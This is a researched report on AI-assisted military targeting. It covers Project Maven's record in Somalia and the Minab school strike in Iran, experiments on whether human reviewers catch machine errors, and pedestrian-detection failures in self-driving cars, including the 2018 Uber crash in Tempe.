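One attack cannot show whether Maven made strikes more or less accurate overall. Shabibi therefore compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when, according to Manson, Maven arrived at the Baledogle airbase. The Intercept published the same investigation as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises its figures:

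| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The last row follows from the first two. If strikes had still killed an average of 0.39 civilians each, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the larger number of strikes, and about 19 from the higher toll per strike.

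The larger number of strikes is consistent with Maven's purposes, which included finding more targets and finding them faster. But other things changed too. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted Obama-era limits on strikes there. Those limits had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and used more private contractors.

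Any of these changes could have raised the number of deaths without new software. The comparison is also less clear because the looser rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" figures include those months. A fair test would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi concedes that this makes it almost impossible to draw firm conclusions.

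The increase in harm per strike is also uncertain. The rates of one in seven and one in five correspond to about 9 of 64 strikes and about 31 of 153. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance would still produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. The figures therefore do not show that Maven made individual strikes more dangerous, but they are evidence against the claim that AI made them safer. A large improvement should have been visible even in crude data, unless the looser rules cancelled it out.

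The number of civilian deaths is disputed. In 2019 US Africa Command maintained that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians. Amnesty International had just published evidence of 14 civilian deaths in five of those strikes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*. The Intercept questioned why the military had classed one of the dead as a terrorist when he was apparently not "associated with al Shabaab", the insurgent group that American forces were fighting.

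Maven's developers also collected thousands of hours of drone footage in Somalia to train the first models, and more than half of the early detections there were wrong. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. Manson writes that the operational risks of getting things wrong were lower there. Manson must mean the risks to the military, because a wrong detection is as dangerous to civilians in Somalia as it is to civilians anywhere else.

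Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The company offered no casualty data in the statements that Bot Mutiny quotes. In 2026 the deputy secretary of defense told Pentagon leaders that the Maven Smart System would become a program of record, which secures its long-term use across the armed forces.

### The school at Minab

The Smart System played a part in the American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets within the first 24 hours. One was the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Boys and girls both attended, in separate rooms, though early accounts described it as a girls' school. After the staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran, they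 phoned parents to come and collect their children. Some children were still waiting when the missiles struck.

A fact-finding mission of independent experts, which the United Nations Human Rights Council set up in 2022, put the death toll at 157, including 123 children (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026)). Airwars identified the same number by name and estimates the total at between 157 and 168. The city's prosecutor counted 156 (Shalev, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026)), while the Iranian authorities reported 168 (Amnesty International, *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026)). Some disagreement is to be expected because the explosion left many bodies unrecognisable, Iran shut down the internet that day, and the government published no list of names.

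The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the attack. It concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from a strike on the neighbouring base (Associated Press, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). It also found that the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). American officials did not answer the mission's requests for information. The White House and the State Department dismissed its findings, mostly by attacking the Human Rights Council rather than disputing the facts of the strike.

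President Trump has given several explanations. In June he said "nobody did that on purpose", and he later said he didn't think the United States was responsible. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, had already told a congressional committee in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike.

### How the record stayed wrong

The building had once belonged to the adjoining Revolutionary Guards base, but the Iranians fenced it off and turned it into a school more than a decade before the attack, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays an account from the Los Angeles Times, reports that analysts reviewed the building several times but nobody updated its entry in MIDB, the official US database of targets. MIDB dates from the 1980s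 and still depends heavily on people entering data by hand. A more automated replacement is years late.

An analyst had noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the target database. An American official told Associated Press that too few people learned of the discovery, and that the staff who prepared targets did not know the building was a school. Seven years later, according to Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, databases carried warnings that the intelligence on potential Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said that senior commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

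Other evidence was public. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, an article for the news site Semafor, mentions Iranian business listings and satellite images in which new walls and a separate entrance were visible. The military therefore had several chances to discover the error:

| Reason to doubt the record | Who could have acted on it | Why it did not stop the strike |
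|---|---|---|
| New walls and an entrance in satellite images | Anyone who compared old images with current ones | Staff reportedly used images seven years old |
| The analyst's note of 2019 | Users of one intelligence tool | The tool had no link to the target database |
| Business listings and other public information | Anyone who searched the internet | Analysts missed it or did not add it to the database |
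| Warnings of outdated intelligence | Senior commanders | They went ahead to save time |

Two further safeguards were weak or missing. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a new campaign, but nobody has established whether Central Command did it. The Pentagon also keeps a no-strike list of hospitals, schools and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who used to work at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told Associated Press that colleagues there knew the list was out of date, and that their work to update it stopped when Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth cut the office.

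### People or software?

In March, Albergotti's sources blamed people. They said the base would have been a "deliberate target", which staff select in advance using intelligence and images, and would have been on a list that Central Command has compiled over decades. People would have reviewed it again in the day or two before the attack. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for a computer-vision check that compares satellite images pixel by pixel, but it is unclear whether anyone did. On this account, AI did not cause the disaster and might have prevented it.

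Bloomberg's investigation, published in September, attributed a larger role to the software. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility, and that the Maven Smart System recommended attacking it on the first day. Some Central Command staff had placed too much confidence in the system's recommendations. The system had also cut the time needed to prepare lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. EconoTimes notes in its summary of the investigation that Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the strike.

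The two accounts reach different conclusions, but both trace the error to a record that people had failed to update. Albergotti's claim that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake may be true of a program that compares old and new images. The program in use, however, relied on the military's records and, if Bloomberg's sources are right, recommended the school. It turned an old entry into a current recommendation without adding false information about the building, and some staff then trusted the recommendation more than the entry justified.

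Accounts also differ on the role of language models. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, an Anthropic model embedded in the Smart System, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes Claude more narrowly, as a tool that scans and summarises documents. Neither reports that Claude proposed the school as a target.

The pace of the campaign explains part of the failure. The military had 1,000 targets to strike in a day. If checking each one against a recent satellite image took ten minutes, the whole list would take about 167 hours, or a little over eight hours for twenty analysts. Experienced staff are scarce, however. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career and that by 2017 he could hardly find people for such jobs. But the targets were buildings on a list that the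 military had kept for decades, so the checks did not have to wait until the first day of the war. Shanahan saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

### Doubt that never reached the decision

The missiles at Minab apparently hit the building that the planners had chosen, and the error was in the building's description in the records. No sensor misread a person, and nobody mistook a child for a fighter. Even a detector that could recognise every child in a photograph would not have helped unless somebody had given it a current photograph of the playground.

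The same kind of error can affect a person, such as a former fighter whose name nobody removed from a list. Somebody may know that the person no longer fights, but the decision-maker sees only a label, which doesn't show how old it is or who disputes it.

The age of a database entry can be reason enough to doubt it. Suppose that 2 per cent of the buildings in a target database change their use each year. The probability that an entry is still correct after *n* years is then 0.98 to the power of *n*, or about 0.92 after four years and 0.87 after seven. If attacking a civilian building is ten times as bad as sparing a military one, the threshold for attacking is 0.909, and any entry left unchecked for five years falls below it. If only 0.5 per cent of buildings change use each year, a seven-year-old entry has a probability of about 0.97. That is above 0.909 but below 0.990, the threshold if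 attacking a civilian building is 100 times as bad. These rates are invented, but software could make this calculation from the date of the last check, before anyone obtained a new image.

CNN's reporting also complicates the legal analysis of the strike. If senior commanders knew that intelligence on their targets was badly out of date, they had a reason for doubt, which could trigger the presumption in Article 52(3) even though the old record itself seemed to raise no doubt. A general warning about a database is weaker grounds than a specific report that one building is a school, but this difference does not matter under Article 57. A commander who has been told that the evidence may be out of date can hardly argue that checking it was not feasible when the only obstacle was haste.

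### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon had still not released its inquiry when O'Connor wrote on 26 November 2026. A general from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April, and the command has held it since. According to Cohen, two initial reviews had indicated American responsibility within a week of the strike. By early July, nobody had ordered the usual third stage, in which analysts examine all the relevant intelligence. One official told CNN the inquiry was meant to replace that stage. One of Cohen's sources disagreed, saying both could have gone ahead together.

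Officers who were still planning strikes on Iran could have used the findings. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had given only a handful of officers access to what investigators learned from the people involved. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections of 3 November. After the Kabul strike in 2021, the Pentagon admitted its mistake in less than a month.

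Without the report, most of what the public knows about Maven's role comes from anonymous sources, some of whom may want to shift the blame to a rival office or to a machine. Several news organisations independently described the outdated record, so its existence is well supported. The claim that staff trusted Maven too much has less support. Establishing what appeared on the screen and how long anyone looked at it would require the system's logs and the investigators' interviews.

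### What changed afterwards

Central Command changed its procedures before publication. With the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, it made dozens of changes to the Smart System, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts determine whether a building has a military or a civilian use. The military has also added more publicly available information about civilian activity near targets and tightened the rules for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

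These changes address the right failure. Before the strike on the school, the system mainly added speed, and now it can also give its users a reason to stop. Larry Lewis, the specialist in civilian casualties, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that only copies existing tasks can speed up the error. He said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. The new functions, which were added only after the strike, are closer to what he has in mind.

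Nobody has published figures on how well the new checks work. The military would need to know how many civilian buildings they miss and how many false alarms they raise. Staff who see too many false alarms may start to dismiss them, the way the commanders dismissed the warnings about old intelligence. As with MinAI, the lack of an alarm does not prove that a building is unprotected, because an ordinary house that has become a clinic may look the same from above and appear in no public listing.

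Maven still cannot correct the official intelligence databases. If it flags an old entry and an analyst confirms that the building is now a school, someone has to update the entry by hand. Otherwise the warning may stay in one system and the error in another, as happened with the 2019 note.

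## Does human review catch the machine's mistakes?

A wrong label in a decision-support system harms nobody until a person accepts it, a point that defenders of these systems stress. One such system, Gospel, proposes targets to Israeli forces. SIGNAL Media quotes Mimran, a lawyer who has taken part in Israeli deliberations on targets, describing it as a tool for commanders "who may choose to disregard the recommendations". This freedom protects civilians only if reviewers use it when the machine is wrong.

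Reviewers may accept a program's bad advice (automation bias) or reject its advice even when it is more reliable than their own judgement (algorithm aversion). Either tendency can get a protected person killed, because a reviewer may accept a false "fighter" label or dismiss a correct warning that children are present.

The *Vincennes* disaster has been used as an example of both trusting a machine too much and trusting it too little. Crootof blames automation bias, while Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. Fogarty's findings don't fit either account well. Experiments can separate the two failings more clearly, because the researchers know when the machine's advice is wrong.

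### Advice that nobody could check

The strongest deference appeared in two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), which used the same drone simulation with 135 students in a laboratory and 423 American adults online. The researchers first showed everyone pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction a drone strike causes. In each of 12 rounds, participants then saw eight grey aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a tick for enemies or a tilde for civilians. One picture reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to recall which mark it had. A robot agreed or disagreed, the participant answered again, and then chose whether to fire a missile.

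The robot did not process the images at all. It contradicted participants in half the rounds, whether they were right or wrong.

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

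Accuracy fell by about 18 points for the students and 24 for the online group in the rounds where the robot disagreed with them. The robot was wrong whenever it contradicted a correct answer, so its advice in those rounds was correct only about 28 per cent of the time for the students and 35 per cent for the online group. In the other rounds hardly anyone changed an answer, so the drop over the whole task was closer to 9 points for the students and 12 for the online group. That is still a large drop, given that the robot's advice was random and contained no information.

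Participants had some reason to give way. They rated their initial confidence at only about 55 out of 100, and those who changed their answers had started out less sure than those who kept them. The online group also thought the robot was better at the task than they were, and nobody learned which answers were right, so nothing in the experiment corrected that belief. But the robot had introduced itself as fallible, and a partner that disagreed half the time might have aroused suspicion.

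The robot's appearance mattered little. A life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than a projection of it. Online, people still changed their minds in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that gave its verdicts in a text box.

Participants were less willing to abandon a judgement of "civilian" than one of "enemy", which is a more encouraging result for civilians. If that holds outside the laboratory, people will be more likely to follow software when it recommends restraint than when it recommends attack.

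### When the evidence stays in view

People resisted bad advice much better when they had something to check it against. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to judge whether aircraft were friendly or enemy from the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. Two of the researchers, Horowitz and Kahn, had given the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. In that survey, reliance on AI followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 survey respondents who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

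After five practice rounds, each person had ten test rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice from a source the researchers described as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the advice was correct, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and it made little difference to them whether the adviser was a machine. How well the adviser had been tested made little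 difference to the public.

Training may explain the cadets' advantage, but so may greater skill at the task. During practice, the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent, barely above chance. The cadets' advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores. But they also took the test three years after the public did, when AI was far more familiar.

The study's finding on algorithm aversion is weaker. It reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, and concludes that aversion was much more common than automation bias. But cadets received AI advice in 44 per cent of 2,360 rounds, and half of those rounds were easy. That makes about 519 easy rounds with advice, and the analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds where the advice matched the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who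 answered correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer would count as averse. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer.

An Australian experiment came closer to testing a decision about a person. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), trainee officers played a gunner protecting colleagues from 500 metres away. They watched clips of about 20 seconds. In some clips an actor took out a rifle or a camera, and in others a gun or a phone. Mock AI labels were correct, incorrect or missing. The trainees had orders to fire only at someone showing hostile intent. That rule is stricter than the law, under which an enemy soldier holding a camera may be a lawful target.

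The labels had no significant effect on 54 trainees who watched clear footage. Their share of correct decisions ranged only from 75.9 per cent with wrong labels to 78.6 per cent with correct ones. The researchers suspected that the task had been too easy, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 trainees, and again found no significant effect.

These numbers cannot rule out an effect that would matter in war. The second group made 324 decisions, or about 108 for each kind of label, so chance alone could produce a difference of around 12 percentage points. Many trainees also said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake.

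The mistakes trainees made unaided are more worrying than any effect of the labels. For the clear clips, the study reports correct decisions of 96.1 per cent for holding fire and 68.9 per cent for shooting, and infers that trainees hesitated to pull the trigger. But in its statistical model, replacing a uniformed man's rifle with an oddly shaped camera cut the chance of a correct decision from 93.7 to 32.1 per cent, so most trainees shot the man with the camera. These results are consistent only if the first two figures are percentages of the choices trainees made, so that 96.1 per cent of their decisions to hold fire were right but only 68.9 per cent of their decisions to shoot were. On that reading, nearly a third of the shots hit someone holding a camera or a phone. An army that adds a human reviewer to catch protected people the classifier misses should first find out how often its reviewers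 make the same error.

### Approving fewer strikes

The largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, directly tested strike approval in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a replica of a real targeting system. According to Shereshevsky's summary in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the system, especially if many civilians were likely to die. More detailed information eliminated this gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

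Shereshevsky's summary gives the direction of the gap but not its size. He calls the work a single study with clear limitations, but it seriously challenges scholars who assume that soldiers will rubber-stamp whatever a machine proposes. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the study's abstract, which adds that explanations led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the system's advice.

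Reviewers can become more reluctant to approve targets without getting better at spotting errors. Suppose a system proposes 100 targets, of whom 90 are fighters and 10 are civilians. Reviewers who distrust it and approve 60 per cent of both groups will approve 54 fighters and 6 civilians. If an explanation reassures them and they approve 80 per cent, they will approve 72 fighters and 8 civilians. In both cases, one in ten approved targets is a civilian. An explanation improves the review only if it makes wrong proposals look less convincing than right ones. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too hard to follow.

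The comparison with human officers also doesn't rule out that reviewers trust both sources too much. If they accept too much from analysts and slightly less from software, they will show aversion to the algorithm and still approve strikes on civilians. The trainees with the camera and the analysts in Kabul made their mistakes without a machine misleading them.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Who took part | What they could check | Result |
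|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Students and online adults | Only their memory of a brief symbol | Most gave way |
| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets and young adults | Features of an aircraft, using a guide | Few followed wrong advice, cadets least |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Trainee officers | The person on the screen | No significant effect |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Israeli military personnel | Details of the proposed strike | More reluctance towards the machine, until it gave more detail |

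All of these studies gave people unreliable advice, so bad advice alone does not explain why their results differed. The robot disagreed at random, the aircraft advice was right or wrong at random, and the Australian labels were wrong half the time. But the Australian trainees could catch a false label by looking at the man it was attached to, whereas the drone participants had no way to discover that the robot's advice was useless.

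Time pressure alone does not explain much either. The drone participants deferred the most, even though they had unlimited time to think after the pictures disappeared. The aircraft task allowed at most ten seconds. Extra time helps reviewers when they can use it to examine the evidence.

Expertise probably contributes, since all the military groups resisted the machine's advice more than the civilians did. But only Kahn and colleagues gave soldiers and civilians the same task, so the other differences between the groups could be due to the tasks. Nobody has varied the image, the quality of the advice, the training and the time within one experiment, so it is plausible but unproven that checkable evidence is important.

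### Hundreds of cases, nearly all of them right

None of these experiments resembles a working day in a targeting cell. In the three studies where the number of rounds is known, participants judged 10 or 12 cases each, and the advice was often wrong. A real reviewer may see hundreds of proposals from a system that is usually right, which is likely to make its errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier automation research, which found that people made more mistakes of this kind when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

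Better software can therefore produce a smaller gain than its error rate suggests:

wrong approvals = proposals × share that are wrong × share of wrong ones that reviewers miss

Much more accurate software can leave civilians barely safer if reviewers come to trust it and catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose one system is wrong about 10 of 100 people, and wary reviewers catch 6 of those mistakes, so 4 get through. Its replacement is wrong about only 4 of 100, but reviewers trust it and catch just 1 in 10 of its mistakes, so on average 3.6 get through.

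Participants in the robot and aircraft experiments also had to commit to an answer before they received any advice, whereas in a targeting cell the machine's proposal usually comes first and the reviewer starts from it. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see a recommendation, or showing it only on request, because such measures reduced overreliance in a study about planning healthy meals. These are sensible precautions, but most of their own participants deferred to the advice even after answering first.

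None of the experiments asked people to judge legal status. Participants had to recall a symbol, recognise an aircraft or see what a person was holding, not decide whether a policeman held a combat function in Hamas. They also never reviewed an outdated record that appeared on every screen. The aircraft study could not measure errors of omission, where people overlook something because the machine raised no alarm.

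The experiments also tested individuals, but many failures of review come from the organisation. Soldiers who say in a survey that they are wary of algorithms may still approve names in 20 seconds, as Lavender's users reportedly did, if their superiors want them to. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of seconds-long reviews were probably incorrect and that the commanders' rules explain how the army used Lavender. They agree that procedures telling staff to trust a program more than its accuracy warrants would cause errors even if the reviewer had no bias.

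### A second look at the same data

An approval by a person can look like a second opinion. How much it adds depends on where that person's information comes from.

In the earlier example of a district of 10,000 people, the looser setting flagged 180 fighters and 490 civilians, so a flagged person has a 27 per cent chance of being a fighter. If an analyst watches the same blurred video, sees the same long object and agrees with every flag, the chance is still 27 per cent, even though a person has now confirmed each target. If the analyst instead recognises half of the wrongly flagged civilians and rejects only those flags, the chance rises to 42 per cent.

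Suppose the army instead consults an informant who also names 90 per cent of fighters and 5 per cent of civilians, but whose mistakes are independent of the software's. The informant and the software would both name 162 fighters and about 25 civilians, so a person named by both has an 87 per cent chance of being a fighter. This is a large improvement, but it is still below the 90.9 per cent threshold for a cost ratio of 10.

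People reviewing a sensor's images can be subject to all of the sensor's limits. *Out of three or four in a room* describes an attack that killed four children and injured four others. An Israeli military investigation blamed a misinterpretation of drone images. More reviewers looking at the same images might well have made the same mistake.

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that analysts should corroborate a model's identification with other kinds of intelligence, such as phone signals or human sources, unless the model's certainty is close to 100 per cent, "and hopefully even then". Corroborating even then is the sounder rule, because a model can assign near-total certainty to a wrong identification. Phone signals would add little if the model had already used them. If a man had acquired a militant's old phone, the model would rate him as suspicious, and an analyst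 who checked the phone would suspect him for the same reason.

Reviewers need to know how each piece of evidence was produced. According to the NZ Herald, intelligence reports to senior Israeli leaders did not indicate how analysts had derived the information. A commander with two such reports cannot tell whether they came from separate sources or from the same program.

### What verification asks of a reviewer

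The duty to verify still applies in full when a machine makes the proposal. Legal scholars including Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute that such software merely assists people, since it can turn them into passive recipients of its output. Responsible Statecraft goes further, claiming that an officer who approves an AI-generated target "is not verifying anything", because nobody can reconstruct why a model with hundreds of millions of parameters reached its answer.

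An officer can check a model's conclusion without understanding its reasoning. At Minab, one recent satellite image could have shown an officer that the building was a school, even if the officer knew nothing about the software that recommended it. Not understanding the model is a much more serious problem when its score is the only evidence. If a program rates a man as a probable militant and the officer has no separate information about what he does, the officer cannot verify the rating. The lawful response is to look for that information, and to treat the man as a civilian if doubt remains.

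*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* argues that armies must take precautions at every stage, including some outside the operator's role. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* calls a last-moment override the least trustworthy way to fix an algorithm's errors, because by then time is short and the decision is often irreversible. Earlier precautions might include auditing the training labels, dating every record and testing the software on local people. The last reviewer is still necessary, because only that person can see what has changed since the tests, but should have to catch only the few errors that everyone else missed.

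Reviewers also need time, and the more proposals they receive, the less time they have for each. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that could generate 50 in a day. A team working ten hours a day would have 12 minutes to review each target, compared with more than three days per target in the human process. In 12 minutes, a reviewer can compare a building with a recent image but can hardly find out what a man has been doing for the past month.

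Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany have explored limits on the strikes themselves. States might presume an AI-assisted strike unlawful if it would harm more than a fixed number of civilians, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Either rule would leave fewer proposed strikes worth reviewing. Shereshevsky concedes that states would struggle to define a high-value target, and that a fixed limit could tempt defenders to place more of their forces among civilians.

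Finally, a reviewer must be free to refuse a proposal. The law already allows this, even when the machine is right, but the freedom can disappear if commanders measure success by the number of targets their staff produce. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that judgement becomes procedural under such pressure. An army can test for this by adding proposals it knows to be wrong to the queue, with no possibility of a real strike, and counting how many its reviewers reject. It can also decide what the software does with a proposal that nobody has had time to examine and, given the rule of doubt, should let it lapse if it is a proposal to attack someone.

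## How do self-driving cars and age checks treat people who may be vulnerable?

A self-driving car keeps moving while its software works out what is ahead, whereas a proposal to attack someone can lapse while a reviewer looks for better evidence. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

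### Changing labels in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the software's output in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
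| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

The software predicted an object's path from its recorded positions and the usual goal of that type of object, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its recorded positions, so each new label caused it to treat Herzberg as a new object while she was crossing the road. An object newly labelled "other" had neither recorded positions nor a goal, so the software assumed it would stay where it was.

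The software had a class for pedestrians, but its design did not account for people who cross away from a marked crossing. It assigned them no goal, and to predict that they would cross, it had to keep classifying them as pedestrians while it measured their movement. The NTSB names this gap as a reason the software neither recognised Herzberg nor predicted her path.

The software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent, but then held off braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator was supposed to take over, but the system gave no alert when the delay began. By the end of the delay, the car could no longer avoid the woman within the braking limits Uber had set, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of a collision. It sounded an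 alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving.

The car could have stopped in time without labelling her correctly if the software had treated an object with an unstable label and an uncertain path as something that might move in front of it. The car was still about 50 metres away when the software first labelled her a bicycle. Uber's limits allowed braking to increase over 1.4 seconds to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, so the car needed about 42 metres to stop from its speed of nearly 45 mph.

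The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact. The agency also blamed Uber for assessing risk inadequately, supervising operators poorly and failing to guard against the complacency that automation encourages. Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs also contributed.

Only the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, faced criminal charges. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, and the company had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, but in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023)). The plea agreement would reduce the offence to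 a misdemeanour if she completed its terms, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*.

### Which pedestrians do detectors miss?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. They labelled people by apparent age and gender, and used existing skin-tone labels from one American dataset. The detectors missed the following shares of each group, on average:

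| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| People with lighter skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| People with darker skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

Even the better pedestrian detectors missed children far more often than adults. The detector that missed the fewest adults (5.1 per cent) still missed 26.6 per cent of children. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) had already found that all 24 top detectors on an earlier benchmark missed children more often than adults.

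Children's smaller size is a likely reason that detectors miss them more often than adults. A 1.2-metre child 20 metres away looks as tall in an image as a 1.8-metre adult 30 metres away, so a detector that needs a certain number of pixels won't find the child until the car is closer. Li and colleagues found that the people the detectors missed tended to be small in the image, as children were.

The skin-tone results are less clear than people often assume in public debate. On average, the detectors missed slightly fewer people with darker skin, and the three detectors with a statistically significant gap all missed more people with lighter skin. But the test included only 789 people with darker skin, all from one dataset. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research that found the opposite, including lower precision for people with darker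 skin in poor light. A manufacturer therefore cannot assume that its own system has no gap, or assume which group a gap would disadvantage.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues examined posture, using almost 195,000 images of pedestrians from 31 European cities. The eight detectors they tested tended to miss people seen from the side more often than people seen from the front or back. This is dangerous because a person crossing in front of a car usually has their side to it.

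The main driving datasets label everyone on foot or in a wheelchair as a pedestrian, so researchers cannot use them to check whether detectors perform differently for people who use wheelchairs or canes. *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (2022) introduced images with separate classes for disabled people and children. In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montreal car park and trained seven detectors on the footage. They scored each detector out of 100 on how well it found, labelled and located people. The best score was 72.2 for people in self-propelled wheelchairs and only 14.0 for people with canes.

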